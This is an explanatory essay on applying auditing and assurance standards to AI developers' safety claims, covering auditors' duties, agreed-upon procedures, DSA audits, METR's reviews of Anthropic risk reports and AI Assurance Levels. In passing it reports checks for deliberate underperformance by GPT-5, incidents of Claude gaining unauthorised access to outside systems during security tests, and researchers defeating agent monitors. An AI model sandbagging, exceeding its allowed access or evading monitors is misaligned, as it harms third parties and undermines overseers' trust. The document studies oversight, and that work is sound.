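The auditor's duties still cover an annual report that is published online, but the auditor does not have to search the company's website for other material. The auditor works from the version the company supplies and need not check that the website displays it correctly. The PCAOB's *AI 20* ("AI" here means auditing interpretation) is more explicit and treats websites as a means of distribution, not as "documents", so auditors have no duty under AS 2710 to read what else is on them. For example, Alphabet's auditor has no duty under that standard to read a model card that Google DeepMind posts separately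 from Alphabet's annual report.

A privately held developer may have no annual report. Ernst & Young wrote in its comments on a proposed US standard, *Proposed Statement on Auditing Standards* (2018), that the vast majority of "non-issuers", companies outside the PCAOB's rules for public companies, do not publish one. The auditor of such a company may never have a duty to read its safety claims.

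The IAASB's first draft of the revised standard, *ISA 720 (Revised)* (2012), would also have required auditors to read documents that accompanied the accounts, if the documents' primary purpose was to help readers understand the accounts or the financial reporting process. Most system cards would have failed this test too. The IAASB had also considered covering documents that help readers understand the company and its environment, where their subject was within the auditor's understanding, but overwhelmingly rejected the idea as subjective, costly and hard to apply consistently.

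Even the narrower test proved too complicated. Respondents worried about a duty with no time limit, and the IAASB's second draft, *Proposed ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2014), limited the rule to the annual report. Auditors can now tell which documents the rule covers, but the company can decide which of its safety claims an auditor will read. A company that wants its auditor to read a system card can put it in the annual report. Under AS 2710, a US listed company can also ask its auditor to consider a separate document.

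### Three safety statements in one annual report

Suppose an AI developer includes part of its latest system card in its 2026 annual report. The passage contains three statements: the company spent its full safety budget of $240 million, two people had to approve every access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) throughout the year, and 0.3 percent of conversations with the model involved misuse. The company, its auditor and the figures are invented.

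A note in the accounts gives spending on safety research as $150 million, which is $90 million less than the budget in the safety document. The auditor is likely to select the budget figure for comparison because it is prominent and the gap is large. Management provides a reconciliation that attributes the difference to the cost of computers that the safety teams shared with product teams. The accounts record that cost under product development.

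The auditor can test this explanation against evidence from the audit. If the product teams did most of the work on those computers, the $240 million figure is misleading and the company should change it. If the safety teams did most of it, the accounts may have $90 million under the wrong heading, which could be a more serious problem. Both figures may also be defensible under different definitions, in which case a sentence explaining the difference might be enough. If the auditor concludes that a figure is materially wrong and management refuses to correct it, the auditor takes the matter to the board and may include it in the audit report.

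**Access to the weights.** The accounts don't cover who can access the model. While testing controls over cloud spending, however, the auditor learned that five engineers each had full administrator rights until November, so any one of them could have copied the weights without a second person's approval. The statement therefore conflicts with what the auditor knows, and the auditor must raise it.

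Management replies that it introduced two-person approval in November and offers to replace "throughout the year" with "since November". The auditor considers whether this fits what they know and checks that the new wording appears in the final version. They do not have to test the approval system, although a SOC 2 auditor might. But they may need to reconsider the risks in the audit, because the same engineers might have been able to alter financial records.

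The auditor noticed this problem partly by luck. If the company had stored its weights in a system unrelated to its finances, the auditor might never have learned who had access, and the company would probably have published the original sentence.

The auditor has nothing in the accounts or the audit files to check the 0.3 percent misuse rate against, and can only stay alert for signs that it is wrong. One sign would be a contradiction elsewhere in the report, such as a statement that the company found misuse in 3 million of 600 million conversations, which is 0.5 percent. A reader who knew about AI might also ask how the company counted. If 0.3 percent is the share that an automated filter caught, and the filter misses half of all misuse, the true rate is 0.6 percent.

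A financial auditor may not think to ask this, and has no duty to test the filter. If they do ask, they may not be able to judge the answer. They could ask management to consult an outside expert, and could request a correction if the expert found the figure badly misleading. More likely, the figure will look plausible and the auditor will not pursue it.

Once the company has corrected the first two statements, the auditor can write "We have nothing to report in this regard." Readers can't tell from this that the auditor had solid evidence about the budget, some relevant knowledge about access, and none about misuse. The misuse statement received the least scrutiny, although it has the most information about how people use the model.

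If the company instead put the same statements in the last section of a SOC 2 report, the auditor would be well placed to spot the false claim about access, provided the weights were in scope. That auditor would probably have no accounts to check the safety budget against, and would usually know no more about the misuse rate than the financial auditor did.

### The ethical bar on misleading information

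Accountants also have an ethical duty that applies whether or not a claim relates to the accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' international code, as quoted by the IAASB in 2014, bars accountants from knowingly being associated with information that they believe contains a materially false or misleading statement. It also covers statements made recklessly and omissions of required information that would mislead. An accountant who discovers such an association must take steps to end it.

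This is why auditors must stay alert while reading about subjects outside the audit. An auditor who came to believe that the 0.3 percent misuse rate was false could not ignore it just because it had nothing to do with the accounts. But the ban applies only to information the auditor knows or believes to be false, so an auditor who has no idea whether the figure is right can leave it alone without breaking the rule.

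The code refers to reports, communications and other information, so it could apply beyond the annual report. An auditor is probably not "associated" with a system card merely because its client published the card. The case for association would be stronger if the client used the auditor's name in the card to support its safety claims.

A related PCAOB interpretation, on controls over financial reporting, tells auditors in the United States to consider whether management has used their name in a way that implies more involvement than the facts support. Its example is a company that claims its auditors "reviewed" its internal control when they had only considered it while auditing the accounts. If management will not correct such a misstatement, the auditor must consider further action. The interpretation does not mention AI, but a developer that wrote "our auditors have reviewed our AI safeguards"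 after an ordinary financial audit would be making much the same mistake.

The ethical duty may be narrower for US accountants. Ernst & Young pointed out in 2018 that the AICPA's code used "misleading" only in relation to an auditor's association with financial statements and records. The firm asked the AICPA to consider changing the code if it adopted the international definition of a misstatement.

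### Does reporting on other information imply assurance?

Standard-setters and auditors have disagreed for years about whether an auditor can describe this reading without appearing to vouch for the text. Before the IAASB's revision, many respondents to its consultations wanted the audit report to explain what auditors did with other information. The IAASB proposed in 2012 that auditors identify the documents they had read and report whether they had found material inconsistencies. They would also have to state that they had not audited or reviewed the documents and gave no opinion or conclusion on them.

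The proposed finding resembled the negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion. The draft was also confusing about whether auditors were providing any assurance. The IAASB asked in one question whether it was clear that auditors were expressing no assurance, but then implied that they were providing some by asking whether "the level of assurance being provided" was appropriate.

One view within the board was that the new duties should rest on the ethical bar, because other information is outside the audit and the boundary between them needed to be clear. Many respondents similarly thought the draft appeared to expand the auditor's work well beyond what a financial audit could reasonably include, and that its vagueness would make the work hard to describe to readers.

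The IAASB replied in 2014 that it had never meant to imply assurance. It still wanted to require more of auditors because it thought their informed reading was valuable to users, so it kept the comparison with the auditor's knowledge. It chose the verb "consider" for this step because other verbs would suggest a different obligation. It also adopted the "nothing to report" wording because readers might mistake a positive or negative conclusion for assurance.

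The IAASB found it difficult to decide how much explanation would help. In 2014 it left out a statement that management is responsible for the other information, because it thought that the point was widely understood and that adding it would make the section look more like an assurance report. It also decided against listing documents that the auditor had yet to receive. The final standard includes both, although it requires the list only for listed companies. The IAASB evidently came to accept that leaving out these details could also confuse readers.

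The argument continued in the United States when the AICPA proposed a standard based on ISA 720. Ernst & Young supported telling readers more about the auditor's work but opposed the proposal, partly because it asked auditors to "evaluate" whether an annual report was consistent with the accounts. The firm preferred "compare" because auditing standards use "evaluate" for the work behind an opinion, so the word might suggest that auditors were obtaining reasonable assurance about the annual report.

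The IAASB's standard also uses the word "evaluate", but includes an explicit statement that the work is not an assurance engagement. That is a reasonable answer for an auditor who reads the standard. It is less helpful to the public, who see only the audit report, though the report includes a statement that the auditor gives no opinion or assurance conclusion on the other information. The model paragraph for that section does not use the word "evaluate", so this objection seems to be more about what auditors might have to do, and perhaps defend in court, than about what readers will think.

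Ernst & Young's concern about expertise is more serious. The firm argued that auditors may not be able to assess statements unrelated to the accounts, and that they would struggle to show compliance with a rule about anything "misleading", especially in the US legal environment. As an audit firm, it had an interest in limiting its liability. But the misuse rate in the example is the kind of claim it described, and requiring auditors to notice misleading statements would not give them the knowledge to do so.

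The firm also wanted auditors to describe their procedures in the audit report, distinguishing the information related to the accounts, which they checked, from everything else, which they only read. Auditors would also state that they had no responsibility to search for omitted information. The firm suggested moving the section to the end of the report, as far as possible from the opinion. It wanted auditors to include the section only if they had received all of the other information, because a report on some of the documents could mislead readers about the rest.

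The AICPA went ahead with a revised standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 137, in 2019. Experiments would be needed to show how readers interpret this kind of wording, but for AI safety statements the firm's proposal to separate the procedures has a clear advantage. The wording "We have nothing to report" applies equally to a safety budget and a misuse rate, whereas readers would learn from a description of the procedures that the auditor compared the budget with the accounts and only read the misuse rate.

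## Partial assurance and assurance of selected parts

Accountants can do several kinds of work that fall between a full audit opinion and a simple reading of other information. They can check a schedule against the accounts, question management about a required disclosure, carry out a fixed list of tests, or write a private letter to the bank that is selling a company's shares. The invented AI developer from the annual report example could use most of these services for its $240 million safety budget, but far fewer for its 0.3 percent misuse rate.

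### Schedules audited in relation to the accounts

A company can hire its financial auditor to report on supplemental information, such as a schedule that breaks down a figure in the accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2701*, this mostly means information that a regulator requires, or that is ancillary to the accounts and comes from the company's accounting records. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the information is free of material errors "in relation to the financial statements as a whole".

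The auditor finds out how management prepared the schedule, evaluates the methods, and reconciles the figures to the accounts or the underlying records. The auditor also tests whether the schedule is complete and accurate where the main audit has not already done so. Management must confirm in writing that it believes the schedule is fairly stated and explain any change in method.

The words "in relation to" weaken the opinion, because the auditor generally uses the same materiality level as for the accounts. If that level were $50 million, a safety budget of $240 million might still pass with an error of $40 million, or a sixth of the total. The auditor must also consider qualitative factors, and must use a lower level if a regulator has set one. If the auditor rejects the accounts or declines to give an opinion on them, the auditor must do the same for the schedule.

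An auditor who has enough evidence for some schedules but not others can give an opinion on those and disclaim the rest. A developer could get an opinion on its safety spending and a disclaimer on a schedule of computing time. The opinion goes in the audit report or in a separate report that refers to it, so the people who use the accounts are the ones who read it. They learn that the company recorded the spending properly, but not whether the spending made any model safer. The misuse rate would normally not qualify, since it doesn't come from accounting records.

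### Required disclosures that auditors don't audit

US accounting standard-setters require some organisations to publish supplementary information with their accounts, such as several years of figures on a public pension plan. Although the standard-setters consider this information essential and have written rules for measuring it, the auditor applies only "limited procedures" under the PCAOB's *AS 2705*. The auditor mainly asks management how it prepared the information, then compares the information with management's answers, the accounts and what the auditor learned during the audit.

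The auditor adds a paragraph about the information to the audit report only if the information is missing or departs materially from the rules, or if the auditor could not finish the procedures or still has substantial doubts about the information. The paragraph does not affect the opinion on the accounts, and in most cases it includes the words "we did not audit and do not express an opinion on such information".

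If the auditor reports no concerns, a reader of the accounts can infer only that the auditor asked some questions and had no serious unresolved doubts after hearing the answers. The PCAOB's approach is better than ISA 720 in one respect, because it provides a model paragraph for an auditor's unresolved doubts about required information, whereas ISA 720 has no set wording for unresolved doubts.

The PCAOB also has rules to stop readers from mistaking this information for audited figures. If management places the information inside the accounts, management must clearly mark it as unaudited, or the auditor must disclaim it in the audit report. The auditor must also disclaim it if the company mentions the auditor's procedures without saying that the auditor gives no opinion, unless the auditor has done enough work to give one. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard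 No. 17* (2013), which contains the original text of AS 2701, includes a similar rule for some voluntary fair value disclosures in supplemental schedules. The company should label them "unaudited" and the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

US accounting rules do not require AI safety figures, so if a developer volunteers them, its auditor only has to read them as other information under AS 2710. If a standard-setter wrote rules for measuring misuse, the auditor would have to ask how the company counted it, which the financial auditor in the earlier example might never have thought to do.

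### Agreed-upon procedures

Agreed-upon procedures are better suited to figures from outside the accounts. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers financial and non-financial subjects. Its examples include passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority, greenhouse gas emissions, and the destruction of fake goods, which the practitioner observes.

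A developer that reports a 98 percent refusal rate could agree on three checks with a practitioner. The practitioner would recalculate the rate from the test log, trace 100 randomly chosen entries to the model's stored answers, and compare the model version in the log with the one on sale. The practitioner might report that the rate was 98.0 percent, that 97 entries matched their stored answers, that three had no stored answer, and that the versions were the same, but would not say whether the three missing answers mattered.

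Another practitioner who did the same checks should get equivalent results, so the procedures can't include "judge whether the answer was harmful" unless a scoring rule leaves almost nothing to judgement. The verbs matter for the same reason. "Recalculate", "trace", "compare" and "inspect" are usually acceptable, while "certify" and "verify" may mislead because they imply a conclusion. "Test" is too vague unless the practitioner describes the nature and extent of the work.

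The main weakness is that the client has to accept the checks as appropriate, and the practitioner makes no representation that they are. The practitioner must also state that further procedures might have revealed other matters. A company could ask the practitioner to recalculate results from a set of easy requests, and the practitioner could do so without error. The IAASB requires a practitioner to refuse the work if they know that the procedures are inappropriate, for instance because someone chose them to bias readers. But a practitioner who knows little about AI may not recognise an easy request.

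Readers should also check whether the practitioner had to be independent, which the report must state. The international ethics code requires practitioners to be objective in this work but not independent, although national rules or the contract may require independence too. The report must also state its purpose and warn that it may not be suitable for any other. For example, a report prepared for an insurer may omit checks that a regulator or customer would have wanted.

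### Comfort letters to underwriters

Underwriters are the banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds. In the United States they can be liable for material errors in the registration statement, the document the company files for the sale, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably. They ask the company's accountants for a comfort letter to help document that investigation. The PCAOB's *AS 6101* sets the rules for these letters.

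The underwriter decides which procedures are sufficient, and the accountants describe what they did. The accountants may compare figures with accounting records, read board minutes and question company officers. On information they have not audited, they can give at most negative assurance, which is a statement that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. They can give it on interim accounts only if they have properly reviewed them. They can give it on later changes in the accounts only for dates less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. From day 135 on, they can report only their procedures and findings.

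The PCAOB says accountants should generally comment only on dollar amounts, or percentages based on them, that come from records under the company's financial reporting controls. They should not comment on other things "merely because they happen to be present and are capable of reading, counting, measuring". For example, they should not normally comment on the floor area of the company's buildings, or on the number of employees except in relation to a particular payroll period. An accountant who could easily count the conversations in a misuse log therefore could not comment on the rate unless the company kept the log under the same controls as its accounts.

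Safety spending is easier to check because the accountants can compare it with the ledger, but the developer's dispute over shared computers might complicate this too. When accountants comment on how a company has divided costs between categories of sales, they must make clear that such divisions are "to a substantial extent arbitrary" and that another method might give a very different result. The same caution would be sensible for costs divided between safety and product teams.

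A comfort letter is for the client and the underwriters, or a few similar parties to a deal. It usually ends with a paragraph forbidding other uses, including quoting it in the registration statement. The company doesn't file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so most investors never see it. It can't support a public claim that accountants have checked a company's safety figures.

### A few assured figures in a longer report

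A practitioner can also give an ordinary assurance conclusion on a few figures in a long document, as is common in sustainability reports. The company marks the chosen figures with a symbol or lists them in a schedule, and the practitioner's conclusion covers only those. Google's *2024 Environmental Report*, for example, identifies selected emissions, energy and water figures as having received limited assurance. That assurance does not cover the surrounding account of Google's environmental plans and achievements.

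A symbol beside a number doesn't show how much work the practitioner did. In a letter to the PCAOB, the US auditors' trade body CAQ (2022) pointed out that an examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. It thought users might be less likely to misunderstand the level of assurance in an examination than in a review. Its members sell both services, but the point is fair, because readers who see any symbol may well assume the number was audited.

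The company usually chooses which figures to submit. It may leave one out because a new measurement isn't reliable enough to assure yet, or because the result is embarrassing. Counting the marked figures therefore doesn't help much. If a developer published 60 safety figures and a practitioner assured four, those four could be the refusal rates for the most dangerous requests or the hours of staff safety training. A reader would do better to check whether the figures that matter for their own decision have the mark.

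Explanations also need separate treatment from the figures they explain. When a company writes "Refusals rose to 98 percent because of our new safeguards", a practitioner may have assured the percentage but not the claim about the cause.

### EY's examination of Meta's content figures

Online platforms' reports are a closer precedent for AI developers than emissions reports are. Meta publishes a regular *Community Standards Enforcement Report* with figures on how much harmful content it finds and removes from Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 it promised an independent audit of these figures. It hired EY, which examined the metrics for the fourth quarter of 2021, and Meta published the result in May 2022.

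EY concluded that Meta had calculated the metrics according to the specified criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects. This is the positive wording of reasonable assurance, so accountants can evidently give a high level of assurance on at least some safety statistics. The figures were also more complicated than a count of deleted posts. For example, Meta estimates prevalence, which is how often users see content that breaks the rules, by having people label a sample of views.

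However, the criteria were Meta's own definitions. EY's conclusion did not cover whether Meta's rules prohibited the right things or whether Meta's metrics captured the harm users suffered. If Meta defined hate speech too narrowly, it could correctly calculate a low prevalence while users saw much more hateful material than the figure suggested. The conclusion also covered only one quarter, so it is not evidence about the figures Meta has published since.

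An AI developer could get a similar conclusion on its misuse rate. It would need a stable definition of misuse, a proper sample of conversations and records of how people labelled them. Readers would then know that the company had applied its definition fairly in arriving at 0.3 percent. That would be much better than a financial auditor's reading. It would probably also reveal a filter that missed half of all misuse, if the criteria required an estimate of all misuse and not just of what the filter caught.

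### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a wider kind of audit. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act's obligations and with any commitments it has made under the related codes of conduct. The obligations include assessing and reducing systemic risks and publishing information about content moderation.

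The auditors must give reasonable assurance. They reach a conclusion on each obligation and then an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one narrow duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed many. Several reports in the first round, which platforms published in late 2024, had negative opinions. The conclusions on individual obligations are a better guide to how serious the failures were.

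If the auditors could not examine something, they must explain why. If the report isn't positive, the platform must set out how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations, or why it won't. It must eventually publish the audit report and its response, although it can remove confidential material. Readers learn much more from this than from EY's conclusion on Meta's metrics, because the platform can't just submit its best figures.

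The hardest part is deciding what compliance means. A platform must assess risks "diligently" and adopt measures against them that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform has done so, and they need more detailed benchmarks before they can test compliance. Even then, a positive conclusion on risk assessment would mean only that the platform had met its legal duty to look for risks and respond to them, not that it was harmless.

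Article 37 also has rules on independence. The auditing organisation can't have provided non-audit services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them for 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still pays the auditor, as in most financial audits.

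### What a safety document would need

Before agreeing to give assurance on a system card, or on one claim in it, a practitioner would mainly have to establish under ISAE 3000 that the criteria are suitable, that the evidence can be obtained, and that the team is competent and independent.

A practitioner who discovers after starting that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing or else modify the conclusion. The company also can't escape a bad result by changing the engagement partway through, because the IAASB requires a reasonable justification for any change of terms, such as a switch from reasonable to limited assurance, and the practitioner can't disregard evidence they have already obtained.

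The partner in charge of an assurance engagement needs training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, but can use outside experts for the rest. The partner must evaluate the experts' competence and objectivity, understand their field well enough, and judge whether their work is adequate, so a firm can't simply attach a biologist's report to its own letter. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts in ISAE 3000 and the standard on agreed-upon procedures, and the changes apply from December 15, 2026.

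The practitioner doesn't have to be an accountant. An AI evaluation group could use ISAE 3000 if it met ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accounting firms. Such a group might find it harder to be independent. If it had helped the developer design a test, it would be checking its own work when it gave assurance on the result. Under *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which apply to audits of US listed companies, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. An evaluator that depended on one developer for most of its income, or for access to unreleased models, might struggle to meet an equivalent requirement.

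### Could a practitioner assure a refusal rate?

A refusal rate could probably meet all four conditions, with some effort. If a developer gave its model 1,000 requests for help with making a biological weapon and the model refused 980, the criteria would have to specify the requests, the model version, the scoring rule, the settings and the number of attempts at each request. They would also have to be neutral, so the developer couldn't remove difficult requests after seeing the results.

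Completeness is harder to meet, because people who want dangerous help will rephrase their requests, use other languages or try known tricks for getting around safeguards. A set of test requests that includes none of these could be acceptable for a claim about plain requests in English, but not for a general claim that the model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests. The practitioner could ask the developer to narrow the claim or widen the test.

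The criteria must also be available to readers, but publishing all 1,000 requests could help people who want to build weapons, and could allow developers to train later models on the test. The developer might publish the selection and scoring rules with a few harmless examples, and show the full set only to the practitioner. The practitioner would then have to decide whether readers could understand the measurement from the published material. If not, the practitioner could restrict the report to users who could see the full set.

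The evidence is fairly easy to obtain if the developer keeps good records. The practitioner could check the logs, rerun tests, and have biologists score a sample of answers without knowing the original scores. The practitioner would also need to decide what counts as a material error. If the biologists disagreed with the developer about ten answers, the rate would change by only one percentage point, but the number of failures could rise from 20 to 30, a 50 percent increase that would matter to a user worried about weapons.

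### Could a practitioner assure that "risk is low"?

The judgement "the risk is low" would fail the first condition as it stands. It doesn't specify whose risk, over what period, or how likely and severe a harm would have to be before the risk was no longer low. A safety framework may define some of these terms, but the practitioner would still have to decide whether the company's definitions were relevant and complete, and experts disagree about that.

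Accountants sometimes examine financial forecasts, so a claim about the future can be suitable for assurance. But the practitioner examining a forecast can compare its assumptions about sales and costs with years of similar data. A developer has no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, or for the behaviour of a model it has only just built. Test results help, but testers may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't find the right way to bring it out.

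Independence is also hard to combine with competence, because many of the people who know most about a new model work for its developer, and others depend on the developer for access. A practitioner could assemble a good team from universities and government institutes, but the team would still be relying on its own expert judgement, with no agreed measure to check it against.

The developer could get assurance on a narrower statement, such as "We ran the tests in our safety framework, and every result was below the framework's threshold for biological weapons." The practitioner could check whether the developer ran every required test, reported all the results and applied the threshold as written. If the framework also required an outside review before release, the practitioner could check whether it took place. A reader would still have to decide whether a model below that threshold was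 safe enough.

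## What outside reviews add to AI safety documents

An accountant would struggle to give assurance that a model's risk is low, but other outsiders regularly comment on such claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk between October 2025 and November 2026. Its researchers can object to a company's reasoning as well as its figures. But they work under agreements with each developer rather than an assurance standard, and those agreements have varied a great deal. If a company mentions only "external testing", readers can't tell what the outsider saw or who decided what to publish.

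### Four kinds of outside work

A developer can summarise an outsider's tests in its own system card, as OpenAI did with METR's and Apollo Research's tests of o1. The developer then controls the text, though the text may still be frank. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned that ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had not tested the final version of the model or fine-tuned it (given it further training), and would need to do both before it could judge the model's dangers reliably. Without this warning, few readers would have known what the tests left out.

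Evaluators also publish their own reports, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These reports give readers the evaluator's own words, though a company may have approved them first. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several developers, that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. The companies in the new report had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

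An evaluator that controls its own text may still depend on the developer for facts. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also gathered evidence of its own by using AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. But an outsider can't easily find out how a company trained a model, and a false answer on the checklist could have led METR to the wrong conclusion.

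A reviewer can also judge whether the evidence in a developer's written argument supports its conclusion, perhaps without testing anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The developer largely sets the scope of such a review because it chooses which claims to defend, although a reviewer can criticize the gaps.

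An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which lets evaluators watch models in training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which is hard to do by testing a finished model.

| Kind of outside work | Who sets the scope | What the outsider sees | Who controls the text |
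|---|---|---|---|
| Tests summarised in the developer's card | The evaluator and developer, usually by private contract | The model, not always in its final form | The developer |
| The evaluator's own report | The evaluator, within the access the developer allows | The model, and sometimes the developer's answers to questions | The evaluator, sometimes subject to the developer's approval |
| Review of a written argument | Largely the developer, by choosing what to argue | The document, sometimes with unpublished evidence | The reviewer, subject to redactions and sometimes a veto |
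| Embedded evaluation | The evaluator, within agreed limits | Internal systems and staff, with some exclusions | Depends on the contract |

Readers also need to know who paid for a review. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens for running them. Other evaluators have different arrangements, and readers can't tell which one applies from the kind of work.

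### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. With both drafts, METR could see what the public would miss and judge whether it mattered.

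METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11, 2026, and a later one it received on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places. METR published both reviews on March 12, with an appendix on the differences between them. Anthropic had not yet published the revised report, so METR could say only that it expected the public text to resemble the one it had seen. A reader who downloaded Anthropic's report that day would have had to work out which review applied to it.

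METR disagreed most sharply in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, but the objection remained in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

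This did not mean that METR thought the risk was high. A company's conclusion can be correct even if its reasons are poor, and a reviewer who rejects the reasons may have no better estimate. The nearest equivalent in assurance is a disclaimer. An auditor's disclaimer comes with the accounts, but METR publishes its objections on its own website, where a reader of Anthropic's report may not think to look.

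METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on very different terms. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment section was "relatively lightweight". The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show a chain of eight claims in that section, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that some kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. Someone with only the text can judge whether the claims fit together and whether the evidence, as described, is enough, but not whether Anthropic described it correctly or left out a test that went badly.

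That section also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may well be useful, but it is not an outside review, because Anthropic made Claude.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

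These two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. The disagreement about the threshold still matters because a developer's safety framework ties its protections to such thresholds. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing METR's May and November reviews needs to check which wording each one uses.

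Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her as writing that, on her reading, a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. This is her own informed opinion, so someone citing METR's finding should use the review's more cautious wording.

### Evidence that the public can't see

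A company may want to keep more of an evaluator's evidence secret when the evaluator has deeper access. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. According to the passages thezvi quotes from METR's wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

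The public therefore has METR's conclusions without all the reasons for them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises this, but investors also read a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the auditor's files. Investors do have a published standard for the work and, for US listed companies, a regulator of auditors. METR's readers have to rely more on its reputation and on what it chooses to disclose about its methods.

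Brinsa also gives an example of what deeper access can add. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but accepted in the private version that the true figure might be higher. METR could compare the two versions and suggest a more informative wording. A reviewer with only the public text would have had no reason to suspect that the company was less certain in private.

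Outside review can also be useful before the reviewer has written anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, but they might not have gone back to the transcripts if they had not been preparing to share them with an outside reviewer.

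Outside researchers can also test a company's safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A reviewer of a risk report can ask whether the monitoring would be good enough if it worked as described, but these researchers tested it and found ways in which it didn't.

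But reviews can be slow. METR published its reviews of the February and August risk reports two to three months after the month in each report's title, and Anthropic issues a new risk report every three to six months. When METR gave its view of the July 15 models in November, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested that model before its release, but the November review did not cover it.

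### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside reviews are hard to compare when one gives the reviewer a veto, another is a three-week exercise and a third provides extensive internal data. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to give readers a common scale. The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the model, so even a dangerous model could receive an AAL-4 audit.

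At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for "frontier" AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best available. AAL-1 was also the highest level reached in practice when they wrote in January 2026. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company.

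At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still less for granted. Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests. At AAL-1, the auditor might rerun the tests and accept the company's word that it supplied the same model it sells. At AAL-2, the auditor might examine internal records to see how staff chose the requests and whether they discarded any results. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out an elaborate deception, such as a specially prepared model backed by false records. Nobody yet has the technology and organisation to do this for a large AI developer.

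The proposal is also wider than most system cards in other ways. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want audits to include models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm too. An auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

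They do not think an audit should remain valid indefinitely. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, add reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated checks for systems that change constantly. Under this rule, METR's November finding would probably need an expiry condition tied to the July 15 models.

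METR has not given its reviews an AAL, and the levels are awkward to apply after the fact. The October 2026 review relied entirely on the company's account, so it seems to belong at the bottom of the scale or below it. The November review's access to unpublished data was closer to AAL-2, but the review covered one kind of risk, not the whole company. Practice may therefore have moved beyond AAL-1 since January.

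### Objections to the proposal

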